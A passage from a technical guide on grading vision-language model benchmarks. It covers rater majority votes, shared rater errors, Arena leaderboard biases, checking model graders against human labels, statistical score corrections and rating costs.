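where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from *n*. With three raters who are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 51.2% of cases and exactly two in 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2 = 38.4%, which makes 89.6%.

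| One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

When each rater is right 80% of the time, going from one rater to three adds 9.6 points, going from three to five adds 4.6, and going from five to seven adds 2.5. In the last row, where most people get the answer wrong, adding raters makes the result worse.

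Raters' mistakes pull a model's score toward 50%, as evenly spread errors in an answer key do. If raters are right 80% of the time about both good and bad answers, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74% with one rater per answer and 85.4% with a majority vote of five. A builder who only needs to rank models can use one rater per answer and use the ratings saved to cover more questions, provided the mistakes affect all models equally.

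A majority vote discards how close the vote was. If three of five raters accept each of a model's answers and two reject it, the model scores 100% by majority and 60% by average. The majority is the better choice when the question has a definite answer and the minority is probably mistaken. For matters of taste, such as which story is better, the minority isn't wrong, and an average keeps its view in the score.

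When raters score answers on a scale, some give higher marks than others, which can distort the averages. Subtracting each rater's own average from their scores removes that difference, provided the software assigns answers at random. Otherwise, a rater who got the worst answers would look strict.

### Mistakes that raters share

The calculation above fails when raters tend to get the same answers wrong. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on three quarters of the answers but only 35% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those answers contain a convincing error. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall. But the majority of five raters is right on 99.9% of the easier answers and 23.5% of the harder ones, or 80.8% overall, instead of 94.2%. Seven or nine raters would do slightly worse than five.

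Good writing can cause shared mistakes of this kind. *CHIRP* (Roger, Humane and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study of language models by Wu and Aji, in which both people and model graders tended to prefer flawed answers to answers that were short or had grammatical errors. The tasks were text-only. With an image, raters can check what is visible, but they may miss a wrong date for a painting or a wrong name for a plant if they don't know the subject.

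Raters, like annotators, can all make the same mistake, so high agreement doesn't prove their verdicts are right. Experts can find these mistakes by checking a sample of unanimous verdicts. If they overturn many, the builder needs better-qualified raters rather than more of them.

### Open-ended answers in CHIRP

CHIRP, a benchmark built by Roger and colleagues, has 104 questions with no single correct answer, about topics such as mood, ethics and what might happen next. The researchers wrote the questions and image descriptions, refined them with GPT-4, and generated the images with DALL-E 3. People then compared two models' answers side by side on five criteria: overall preference, relevance and completeness, understanding and reasoning, invented content, and detail.

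The 20 models tested differed only in size. Each combined one of five language models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with one of four image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers. The researchers recruited English speakers aged 18 to 50 through CloudResearch, an online survey service. A survey on language-model size collected 520 comparisons, and another on encoder size collected 312. One person judged each comparison in both surveys. A third survey collected 2,600 comparisons across all 20 models but asked only about overall preference.

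In the two size studies, each participant judged a single pair, which took about two minutes, so fatigue can hardly have mattered. Each VQAonline expert read 120 answers. Builders who assign long batches should shuffle the questions separately for each rater, so that raters don't all reach the same questions when they are tired. Repeating some early items near the end of a batch shows whether a rater's standards have drifted.

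GPT-4V and LLaVA-34B judged the same pairs. One version of the GPT-4V prompt asked for reasoning before the verdict.

| Judge | Chose the larger language model | Chose the larger encoder | Agreement with people, language-model study (kappa) | Agreement with people, encoder study (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.5% | 61.3% | – | – |
| GPT-4V, with reasoning | 79.4% | 66.4% | 69.3% (0.11) | 64.5% (0.22) |
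| GPT-4V, verdict only | 76.5% | 65.2% | 67.5% (0.10) | 63.7% (0.20) |
| LLaVA-34B | 66.5% | 53.0% | 60.8% (0.01) | 50.0% (0.00) |

The kappas are low because the researchers calculated chance agreement separately for each pair of models. If people and GPT-4V both usually prefer the larger of two models, they will often agree without noticing the same things in the answers. For GPT-4V with reasoning in the language-model study, agreement of 69.3% and a kappa of 0.114 imply chance agreement of about 65%. GPT-4V and the participants therefore broadly agreed on which models were better, but hardly at all on which questions were exceptions. Part of that disagreement must come from differences among people, which the study can't measure because only one person judged each comparison.

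Only human ratings rose with every increase in encoder size. GPT-4V rated the second-smallest encoder surprisingly high, and LLaVA-34B gave all four nearly the same score. Roger and colleagues also report no discernible relation between encoder size and performance on six existing benchmarks, including GQA (a set of questions about everyday scenes), VQA v2 and MM-Vet.

The benchmark scores in the paper don't fully support that claim. Across the four models in the encoder study, accuracy rose at every step on both GQA (34.8%, 42.5%, 43.6% and 47.7%) and VQA v2 (from 51.8% to 63.0%). Scores on TextVQA, MM-Vet and the other benchmarks went up and down. The human ratings therefore separated the models better than the model graders did, but no more clearly than two of the older benchmarks. Size is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a larger model doesn't always give better answers.

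Roger and colleagues found that people contradicted one another more often than GPT-4V contradicted itself. They counted a contradiction when the preferences on a question formed a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In the human studies, a different person judged each pair, so a circle could form even if everyone was consistent. Three people who rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B will produce one if the first judges A against B, the second B against C and the third C against A. A grader can also avoid circles without being accurate, for example by always picking the longer answer.

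### Raters who ask a chatbot

Crowd workers can paste the question and the answers into a chatbot and submit its rating as their own. The builder then pays for human judgment but gets a model grader's biases. The votes also become less independent, because workers who use the same chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose two of five raters submit the verdict of the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, as are the other three raters on their own. When the chatbot is right, the majority is right unless all three of the others are wrong. When the chatbot is wrong, all three of the others must be right. The majority is therefore right in

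0.8 × (1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>) + 0.2 × 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 89.6%

of cases, exactly as often as a majority of three independent raters. If three of the five use the chatbot, its verdict always wins, and five raters are no better than one.

Few CHIRP participants appear to have copied GPT-4V. If a share *s* of them had submitted its verdicts and everyone else had agreed with it only by chance, kappa would have equaled *s*. The kappas were 0.11 and 0.22, so at most about a tenth of the participants in one study and a fifth in the other could have copied it. This estimate doesn't rule out that participants used other chatbots, or GPT-4V with a prompt that led to different verdicts.

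A builder can run the same check by having a few popular chatbots judge the test items and comparing the chatbots' mistakes with each rater's. Honest raters will share some of those mistakes, but a rater who repeats nearly all of one chatbot's unusual errors is probably using it. Asking raters for written explanations is a weak safeguard, since a chatbot can write those too.

### Public votes on image conversations

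Some websites let anyone act as a rater by uploading an image, asking a question and voting for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used such a site to collect 8,076 votes on more than 20 models in 102 days. Voters could also declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. The left answer won 2,932 times and the right one 2,839 times, so there was no clear sign of position bias. On 100 samples, voters agreed with two experts 72.5% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.59.

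A larger site, Chatbot Arena, added images in June 2024 and collected 17,429 votes on them in about two weeks, according to LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024). In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) released 230,000 image conversations from the site, including 30,000 with votes from about 14,000 users. The site was free, required no registration and didn't yet have a multilingual interface. Judging by the languages and topics, the researchers think most users lived in North America, Europe or East Asia and worked in science or technology.

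Four PhD students judged 516 of the English comparisons as experts, and the model ranking based on their choices had a Spearman's rho of 0.87 with the public's. On 100 comparisons, leaving out ties, users and experts agreed 72% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. When ties counted, those figures dropped to 56% and 59%. If each comparison had one right winner and all mistakes were independent, the figures without ties would mean experts were right about 87% of the time and users about 80%. But the PhD students probably had much in common with the site's technically minded users, and shared tastes would raise agreement without making either group more accurate.

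Voters often ask about things they don't know, such as who painted a picture, so they may not notice a wrong answer. Chou and colleagues stress that the votes measure preference rather than factual accuracy.

Rankings also differed by language. InternVL2-26B, an open-weight model from China, came eighth among 17 models in English, fourth in Chinese and 14th in Russian. Gemini 1.5 Pro came fourth in English and seventh in Chinese. The votes alone can't show whether a model works better in one language or its style appeals more to that language's speakers, and the expert check covered only English. A builder who needs scores for several languages should recruit native speakers of each and report the results separately.

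### Length, formatting and the statistical correction

The leaderboards turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference between two strengths. To correct for style, Chou and colleagues added the difference in style between the two answers:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β<sub>1</sub> − β<sub>2</sub> + γ*z*))).

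Here *z* is the difference in a feature such as length, converted to a common scale, and γ measures how much that feature sways voters. The fit estimates β and γ together from all the votes. For length, γ was 0.27 overall. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on this scale would win 57% of the time. The effect varied with the task:

| Type of request | γ for length |
|---|---|
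| Captions | 0.46 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 |
| Humor | 0.30 |
| Reading text in the image | 0.25 |
| Diagrams | 0.20 |
| Coding | 0.20 |
| Homework | 0.19 |
| Identifying people, places or objects | 0.17 |

Formatting mattered much less. The overall γ was 0.05 for bold text and slightly negative for lists and headers. Voters also liked answers that named more specific people, places and things, especially when they had asked the model to identify something.

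Length probably matters most for captions because both answers are usually acceptable. Voters called both answers bad in 11% of caption comparisons, compared with 31% for homework. InternVL and Reka Flash wrote unusually long answers for their class, and they fell in most categories after the style correction, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose.

The correction estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same style. It doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may also remove credit that a longer answer deserved. A builder who wants to know which model is more accurate still needs raters who check the facts.

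### The current leaderboard and its critics

Chatbot Arena is now called Arena. Its image leaderboard had 532,681 votes on 79 models in October 2025, according to LMArena's *Vision Arena* (2025), and 694,202 votes on 102 models by March 13, 2026, according to Arena (2026). On the March list, Google models held first, second and fourth place and an OpenAI model came third, with scores from 1288 down to 1274 and margins of error between 8 and 13 points. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *D* points higher wins with probability

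1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>).

With a 14-point lead, the first-place model would be expected to beat the fourth-place model 52% of the time. Arena gives the first a possible rank of 1 to 4 and the fourth 1 to 6. The site has since added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting some companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In the study's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. An experiment on the real site showed that testing several versions could produce an advantage even when they were identical or nearly identical.

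The number of votes determines how much of such a gain is luck. The best of ten equally good versions will on average score about 1.5 standard errors too high. With a margin of error of 8 points, like that of the leading model in March, this is about 6 points. A gain of 100 points therefore means that the versions really differ or that their scores are based on very few votes. If they really differ, the company releases a version that voters like better, but rivals without the same private access can't choose among as many versions.

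*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out another risk, that developers may fit their models to the prompts and formats popular on the site. This could matter a good deal for image prompts. Chou and colleagues found that people who chatted with a model of their choice asked more about homework and diagrams, while the anonymous comparisons that produced votes had more requests for captions, humor and creative writing. Length sways voters most on those last three kinds of request.

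Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records changes that address part of this criticism. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes after its public release. The new votes correct for luck in the private test but don't limit how many versions a company can try. Arena also removes votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, limits repeated prompts and discards conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering. The last filter affects less than 4% of votes.

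In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through, which brought in longer and harder prompts. These votes had two new biases. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, much as Chou and colleagues had done for style. The correction also covers the image leaderboard.

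## Checking a grader against people and correcting its scores

Builders can seldom afford to have people judge every answer, but they can have people judge a sample and use those verdicts to measure how often a model grader is wrong. They can then use the same verdicts to correct the grader's scores on the remaining answers.

### Drawing and judging the sample

The human-graded sample should cover every model in the comparison, every type of question and every score level. A random sample may contain too few wrong answers to measure precisely how often the grader catches them. If a model is right 90% of the time, 300 random answers include only about 30 wrong ones. If the grader catches 85% of those, its estimated catch rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

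Drawing extra answers from the rarer groups fixes this, as long as the builder weights the results afterwards. Suppose a grader passes 8,000 of 10,000 answers, and the builder draws 150 of the passed answers and 150 of the failed ones. People find that 144 of the passed answers (96%) and 45 of the failed ones (30%) are correct. That makes 63% of the sample correct, but passed answers are four times as common as failed ones in the full set, so the true share is

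0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82.8%.

The error rates need the same weights. In the raw sample, the grader passed 144 of the 189 correct answers, or 76%. After weighting, that share is 0.768 / 0.828 = 93%.

At least three people should judge each answer without seeing the grader's verdict, since someone who knows the verdict may go along with it. They should work from the same instructions and reference answers as the grader, or some disagreements will come from the difference in information. If the builder rewrites the grader's prompt to fix the errors, they should test the new version on a fresh sample, because it may work unusually well on the old one.

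The report should give both the grader's sensitivity, the share of correct answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a model is right 90% of the time, a grader that passes everything agrees with people on 90% of its answers, but the grader's sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. Ye and colleagues, for example, checked 570 verdicts and gave separate figures for wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected.

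A grader's agreement with people should be compared with how well people agree with each other. *MULTIVOX* (Selvakumar, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tests voice assistants on spoken questions about images and videos. Three experts and GPT-4.1-mini independently scored 300 answers from 1 to 5. The experts agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.82 and with the grader at 0.78, so the grader was almost as consistent with the experts as they were with each other. The grader also came within one point of the experts on 92% of the answers, but this is much weaker evidence, because a grader that always gave a 3 would be within one point of every score from 2 to 4.

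Whether a grader agrees well enough with people depends on how well people agree with each other. On Libovický and colleagues' questions about photographs, the grader's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.81 for Czech questions in Czech and 0.80 for Slovak questions in Slovak. But the two human annotators had a kappa of 0.65 on the Czech questions and 0.90 on the Slovak ones. Kappa and correlation are nearly equal for yes/no verdicts with similar pass rates, so the grader did about as well as anyone could expect in Czech and fell short of a person in Slovak. The comparison slightly favors the grader, because its correlation is with the annotators' combined verdict, which is probably less noisy than one person's.

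### What published checks have measured

Researchers have published many checks of graders against people, but the methods differ too much to rank the graders by the results. *Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a grader of model-generated text, images, audio and video. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini as the grader in a study of vaguely worded questions about images from Korean websites. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to classify whether a VLM's output drew on the image, the accompanying text or neither. *VisionThink* (2025), which describes a method for training VLMs, used a text-only grader that marked answers right or wrong.

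| Study | Sample | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 1,499 outputs | Judged the outputs without seeing the grader's criteria | 70.8% agreement |
| Choi and colleagues | 250 answers | Rated the grader's verdicts from 1 to 5 | Correlation of 0.82 |
| Selvakumar and colleagues | 300 answers | Scored the answers on the grader's scale | Kappa of 0.78 |
| *Source-Modality Monitoring* | 100 outputs | Followed the grader's instructions | 88% agreement |
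| *VisionThink* | 1,000 cases | Looked for wrong verdicts in a user study | No errors |

The lowest figure comes from the most demanding comparison, in which Patel and colleagues' grader checked one part of a response at a time against a list of criteria, while people saw the whole response and judged that part freely. An output passed only if it met every criterion. Relaxing that rule raised agreement to 73.2% at most, so its strictness explains little of the gap.

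The researchers reviewed a small sample of disagreements. When the grader was stricter than people, the criteria usually hadn't allowed for every good way of answering. When it was more lenient, the request was usually to edit an image or video, and the result had strayed from the original. The 70.8% therefore measures the criteria as well as the grader, unlike Kim and Jung's check, in which people applied the grader's own criteria.

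Patel and colleagues also report Scott's pi, which corrects for chance much as Cohen's kappa does but assumes that both graders pass the same share of answers. Pi was 0.41 overall. Videos had the highest raw agreement, at 74.4%, but a pi of only 0.31, while texts had 70.9% and a pi of 0.34, so the verdicts on videos must have leaned more heavily toward either pass or fail.

Choi and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 is harder to interpret. Their four raters scored how appropriate GPT-5-mini's verdicts were instead of grading the answers themselves. A perfect grader would get a 5 every time, and ratings that never vary can't correlate with anything. People who see a verdict and its justification may also be more likely to agree with it than people who grade the answer themselves. The study also compared four model graders on the same answers and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867, but that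 shows only that the models agree with each other. All four could share the faults the researchers found in GPT-5-mini's weaker verdicts, mostly leniency and superficial keyword matching.

The sample had 50 answers from each fifth of the score range. This is a good way to find errors at every level, but it tends to raise correlations. Suppose a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the true scores are spread evenly over the scale, the correlation between true and measured scores is 0.82. If the true scores cluster more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same errors give a correlation of 0.60.

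*VisionThink*'s result, no errors in 1,000 cases, looks the most impressive. If the cases were independent, the true error rate should be below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of finding no errors would be about 5%. But other text-only graders have made errors on several percent of answers, so the cases may have been easy, or the reviewers may have seen the grader's verdicts first. A builder shouldn't count on getting the same result on a new benchmark.

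### Ranking models and judging single answers

A grader can rank models well while making many mistakes on individual answers. Libovický and colleagues checked five VLMs by hand, and the grader ranked them in the same order as people did for every country and language, although its correlation with people on individual answers was only 0.81. Averaging over 100 to 200 questions cancels many of the errors, and the models were far apart. On questions about Slovakia asked in Slovak, for example, people accepted 24% of the best model's answers and 1% of the worst's.

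The gaps between models were less reliable than their order. On the Czech questions in Czech, people accepted 12.4% of Gemma 3's answers and 5.8% of Idefics', a lead of 6.6 points. The grader's scores showed a lead of only 3.6 points (11.1% against 7.5%), because it wrongly accepted about 4 of every 100 answers from Idefics but almost none from Gemma 3. Errors of this size could reverse the order of two models that were really 3 points apart.

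*Judge Model for Large-scale Multimodality Benchmarks* describes its grader, Gemini-3-pro, as typically 0.1 to 0.3 points stricter than people on a five-point range, but says it ranks the three models in the same order. The ranking matches the human averages for every kind of task, but the paper's scores don't show uniform strictness. The table gives the grader's average score minus the three people's average.

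| Model | Text | Audio | Video | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | +0.10 | +0.25 | +0.54 | +0.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.37 |

The grader scored Gemini-2.5 higher than people did on every kind of task. In seven of the other eight cases, its scores were equal to or lower than theirs. On images, Gemini-2.5 led Qwen-2.5 by 1.06 points in the human scores and 1.62 in the grader's. The grader would produce this pattern if it favored its own model family, or if it marked good answers higher and bad answers lower than people do. Phi-4's image scores fit the second explanation less well, because it was the weakest model there but got almost exactly the human score. There were only 50 image tasks, and the human raters differed by a full point on Qwen-2.5's average. Adding 0.2 points to every score to offset the grader's reported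 strictness would push Gemini-2.5's scores further above the human ones.

### Testing whether a grader can replace a rater

None of these figures settles whether a grader is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes/no result:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and so does the grader.
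2. The tester sets one person aside and compares, item by item, how well the grader and that person match the other people's labels.
3. Let *a* be the share of items on which the grader matches the others at least as well as the person does, and *b* the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the grader. Ties count toward both.
4. A statistical test checks whether *a* is greater than *b* − ε. The allowance ε reflects the extra cost of human labels, and the researchers suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
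5. The tester repeats this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that, on 100 items, the grader matches the others better than the person does on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. Then *a* is 0.88 and *b* is 0.92. The difference has a standard error of about 0.045, so with ε = 0.2 the test statistic is (0.04 − 0.2) / 0.045 = −3.6, and the grader clearly wins. With ε = 0.1 it is −1.3, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The grader can therefore win even if it matches the others slightly less often than the person does. Because an expert's labels cost more than a crowd worker's, ε is set higher for the expert, so the same results can justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker.

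Two of the researchers' ten datasets contained images. In one, six trained annotators scored features of skin lesions that can indicate melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six and GPT-4o against none, although their correlations with the human scores were close, at 0.73 and 0.67. All the models passed the test for color features, but they did worse on shape, such as whether a border was irregular. In the other dataset, people described abstract tangram figures, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed. Both tasks involved labeling images, so the results don't show whether these models could grade VLM answers.

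The test treats the people's judgment as the truth. If they all miss the same convincing error, a grader that also misses it will pass. If they disagree a lot, the grader will usually fail, however good it is. Passing also doesn't rule out favoritism. In a sample with 20 answers from each of five models, a grader that was too generous on four of one model's answers would have only four mistakes in 100.

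In crowdsourcing, the same people seldom label every item, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require them to. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a fixed number of human labels for each, and replaces one of those labels with the grader's. The grader passes if agreement among the mixed labels isn't meaningfully lower than among the original all-human labels. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in about half of the real setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

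### Correcting for known error rates

A grader's error rates can also correct its scores. Let *t* be the true share of correct answers. The grader passes some of the correct answers and, by mistake, some of the wrong ones, so the share it passes is

observed = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

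Suppose the grader passes 70% of the answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. The true share of correct answers is (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.80 = 68.75%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the same grader passed 30% of a weaker model's answers, the true share would be 0.15 / 0.80 = 18.75%, because wrongly accepted answers would far outnumber wrongly rejected ones.

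The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for judging graders by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks graders in the same order as J. A low J makes the correction nearly useless. Without explanations, Cai and colleagues' graders passed 76.7% of correct answers and rejected 42.4% of wrong ones, so J was only 0.19. Dividing by that turns a one-point error in the observed pass rate into an error of more than five points.

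Uncertain error rates also make the corrected score uncertain. If the builder knows only that the sensitivity is between 0.92 and 0.97 and the specificity between 0.80 and 0.90, a pass rate of 70% could mean a true share from 65% to 73%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in the estimation and lets them differ between parts of the evaluation set. According to the paper, most projects either treat the grader's output as the truth or apply rougher fixes, such as combining several prompts.

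### Error rates that differ between models

Like evenly spread errors in an answer key, grading errors that are equally common for every model leave the ranking intact. Error rates that differ between models can reverse it. In this example, model A is slightly better, but model B writes persuasive explanations that make the grader more lenient:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 72% | 70% |
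| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Share the grader passes | 67.6% | 75.4% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 65.9% | 76.2% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 72% | 70% |

The grader wrongly puts B ahead by 7.8 points. Correcting both scores with the average error rates widens that lead to 10.3 points, because the correction divides by J. Only correcting each model's score with its own error rates restores the right order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise finds that comparing models is more fragile than estimating one model's score, since the assumptions behind a correction may not hold equally well for every model.

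The human checks suggest that a grader's error rates often differ between models. The grader in *Source-Modality Monitoring* was more lenient than people toward very short outputs from older models such as LLaVA and InstructBLIP. An overall agreement of 88% doesn't show this, so each model needs enough human labels to estimate the grader's error rates on its outputs.

Adjusting scores for a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers, is risky without human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on machine-written summaries. People's scores also rose with length (correlation 0.79), so the adjustment removed useful information. The share of the best summaries it found fell from 0.52 to 0.43 across 20 articles. The method helped only on data where people didn't share the grader's preference. Before adjusting for length, a builder should check whether people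 also give longer answers higher scores.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a way of combining a few reliable labels with many cheap predictions. In its simplest form,

estimate = grader's average on all answers + average of (human score − grader's score) on the sample.

Suppose the grader passes 70% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 300, it passes 213 (71%) and people pass 209 (69.7%). The human pass rate is 1.3 points lower, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 70% minus 1.3 points, or 68.7%. This is lower than the 69.7% from the human verdicts alone because the grader passed a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more good answers.

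The method doesn't require the grader to be accurate. If the grader is consistently too generous, the second term subtracts the excess. But the human verdicts must be right on average, and the sample must be random or correctly weighted. The sampled answers must also come from the model whose score the builder wants to correct. To compare two models, people can judge both models' answers to the same questions, and the builder can apply the formula to the differences in score.

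A poor grader can make the simple version less precise than the human labels alone. A weighted version avoids this:

estimate = people's average on the sample + *w* × (grader's average on all answers − grader's average on the sample).

With *w* = 1 this is the simple version, and with *w* = 0 it ignores the grader. If the graded set is very large and *w* has its best value, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the human and grader scores. A sample of *n* human labels is then worth

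*n* / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a grader. With 300 labels and a correlation of 0.8, this is 300 / 0.36, or about 833. A correlation of 0.5 makes them worth 400, and 0.9 about 1,580. These figures need a very large graded set. On a benchmark with 1,500 questions, 300 labels and a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 615.

We can compare the methods using the grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85. In this example, the true share of correct answers is 68.75%, people label a random sample of 300 answers, and the graded set is again very large.

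| Method | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.7 points | 300 |
| Error-rate formula, with rates from the sample | 1.9 points | 569 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple version | 1.6 points | 795 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted version | 1.6 points | 869 |

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. The error-rate formula is still useful when the labels come from a sample with a different share of correct answers, such as an earlier check of the same grader. The builder then has to assume that the grader's error rates haven't changed.

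### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of the questions, and the grader also gives wrong verdicts on 10% of the answers. At best, for the purpose of estimating the score, the grader rejects every wrong answer and all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. It then rejects 20% of the answers, and half of those are correct. A rejection is no better than a coin toss as a sign that the answer is wrong. The squared correlation between the verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so 300 human labels are worth 540. More generally, if the model is wrong on a share *e* of the questions and the grader's verdicts are wrong at least as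 often, the squared correlation of a grader that does better than chance is at most

(½ − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

which is always below one half. The human labels therefore never become worth more than double.

A good answer key postpones this problem, because a grader that only compares an answer with a reference doesn't have to solve the question itself. But even this kind of grader becomes less useful as models improve. For a model that was right 69% of the time, the grader in the comparison above made 300 labels as informative as 869 would be without it. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it misgrades 5.5% of the answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, slightly more than the 5% the model gets wrong. The 300 labels are then only as informative as 477.

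When Dorner and colleagues tested correction methods on real data, the savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit. A builder can estimate the savings in advance by having people label 100 answers from the strongest model and calculating ρ². If ρ² is 0.3, grading every answer with the model grader would make each human label worth at most 1.4 labels used alone.

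## What grading costs and how to divide a budget

A benchmark's builder pays once for the questions, the answer key, any wrong answer options and an audit of the key. Human ratings and calls to a model grader are the main costs that recur with every model tested. The best way to divide a budget therefore depends on how many models the benchmark will test.

### One-off and recurring costs

Suppose 20 models each answer a benchmark of 3,000 short-answer questions about images once, giving 60,000 answers. Assume that crowd workers earn $15 an hour and need 30 seconds to write or judge a short answer, so each answer or verdict costs 12.5 cents. The totals below exclude the cost of the images, the questions and running the 20 models, since the benchmark's builder needs those however the answers are graded. They also exclude platform fees and the builder's time.

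With three raters per answer, each model costs 3,000 × 3 × $0.125 = $1,125. Raters who look at the image can work without a key, but a string rule or a text-only grader can't. Ten reference answers per question, as in VQA, cost $3,750. An audit in which two people each spend a minute on every question adds $1,500. This $5,250 stays the same however many models use the key, so the cost per model falls:

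| Models tested | Key and audit, per model | Three raters, per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,250 | $1,125 |
| 5 | $1,050 | $1,125 |
| 20 | $263 | $1,125 |
| 100 | $53 | $1,125 |

If a string rule does the grading at no extra cost, the answer key costs less than human raters once five or more models are graded. If people also check 300 of each model's answers, at $112.50 per model, the key costs less once six or more are graded.

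Writing wrong options for multiple-choice questions is another one-off cost. An automated system like AutoConverter might make 20 model calls per question, counting revisions, or 60,000 calls for the whole benchmark. Grading 20 models once takes the same number of calls. Paying one person to spend a minute on each finished question would add $750.

### What LAVE's human ratings cost

Mañas and colleagues reported what they paid the people who judged answers for LAVE, their text-only grader. Workers got $0.15 for a batch of ten questions, or $0.20 for questions from OK-VQA, some of which needed fact-checking. Five people judged each answer. The main test set had 2,450 answers for each of nine combinations of model and dataset, four of which used OK-VQA:

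- Other datasets: 12,250 answers × 5 raters × $0.015 = $919
- OK-VQA: 9,800 answers × 5 raters × $0.02 = $980

The total is about $1,900 before platform fees, or 7.5 to 10 cents for five verdicts on an answer. The researchers used another 4,000 answers while developing the prompt, and grading those adds $300.

At $15 an hour, $0.15 pays for 36 seconds of work, or 3.6 seconds per question. In that time, a worker has to look at a photograph, read a question and an answer, and decide whether the answer is right. That may be long enough to check the color of a bus. For OK-VQA, the pay covers 4.8 seconds, which is too little time to look anything up. A worker who spends ten seconds on each ordinary question earns $5.40 an hour, and one who spends 30 seconds earns $1.80.

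Piece rates this low encourage workers to rush. Mañas and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States or Canada who had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. These requirements exclude people with a poor record but don't give the rest a reason to slow down. Rushing could have contributed to the raters' modest agreement, along with the ambiguous questions and answers. A builder can test for this by paying five people by the hour to each judge 200 of the same answers, which costs about $125 at 30 seconds per verdict. If agreement rises, the original pay was probably too low for careful work.

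A fairer method is to time a small pilot and derive the piece rate from it:

pay per verdict = hourly wage × median seconds per verdict / 3,600.

At $15 an hour and 30 seconds per rating, each rating costs 12.5 cents, more than eight times LAVE's usual rate. The 110,250 ratings in LAVE's test set would then have cost about $13,800.

Experts cost far more. If a specialist earns $60 an hour and needs three minutes to judge a long answer like those in VQAonline, each verdict costs $3. Grading all 60,000 answers once would cost $180,000. At these rates, few builders could afford to have experts grade more than a sample. A hundred answers from each of the 20 models would cost $6,000.

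### Prices of model graders

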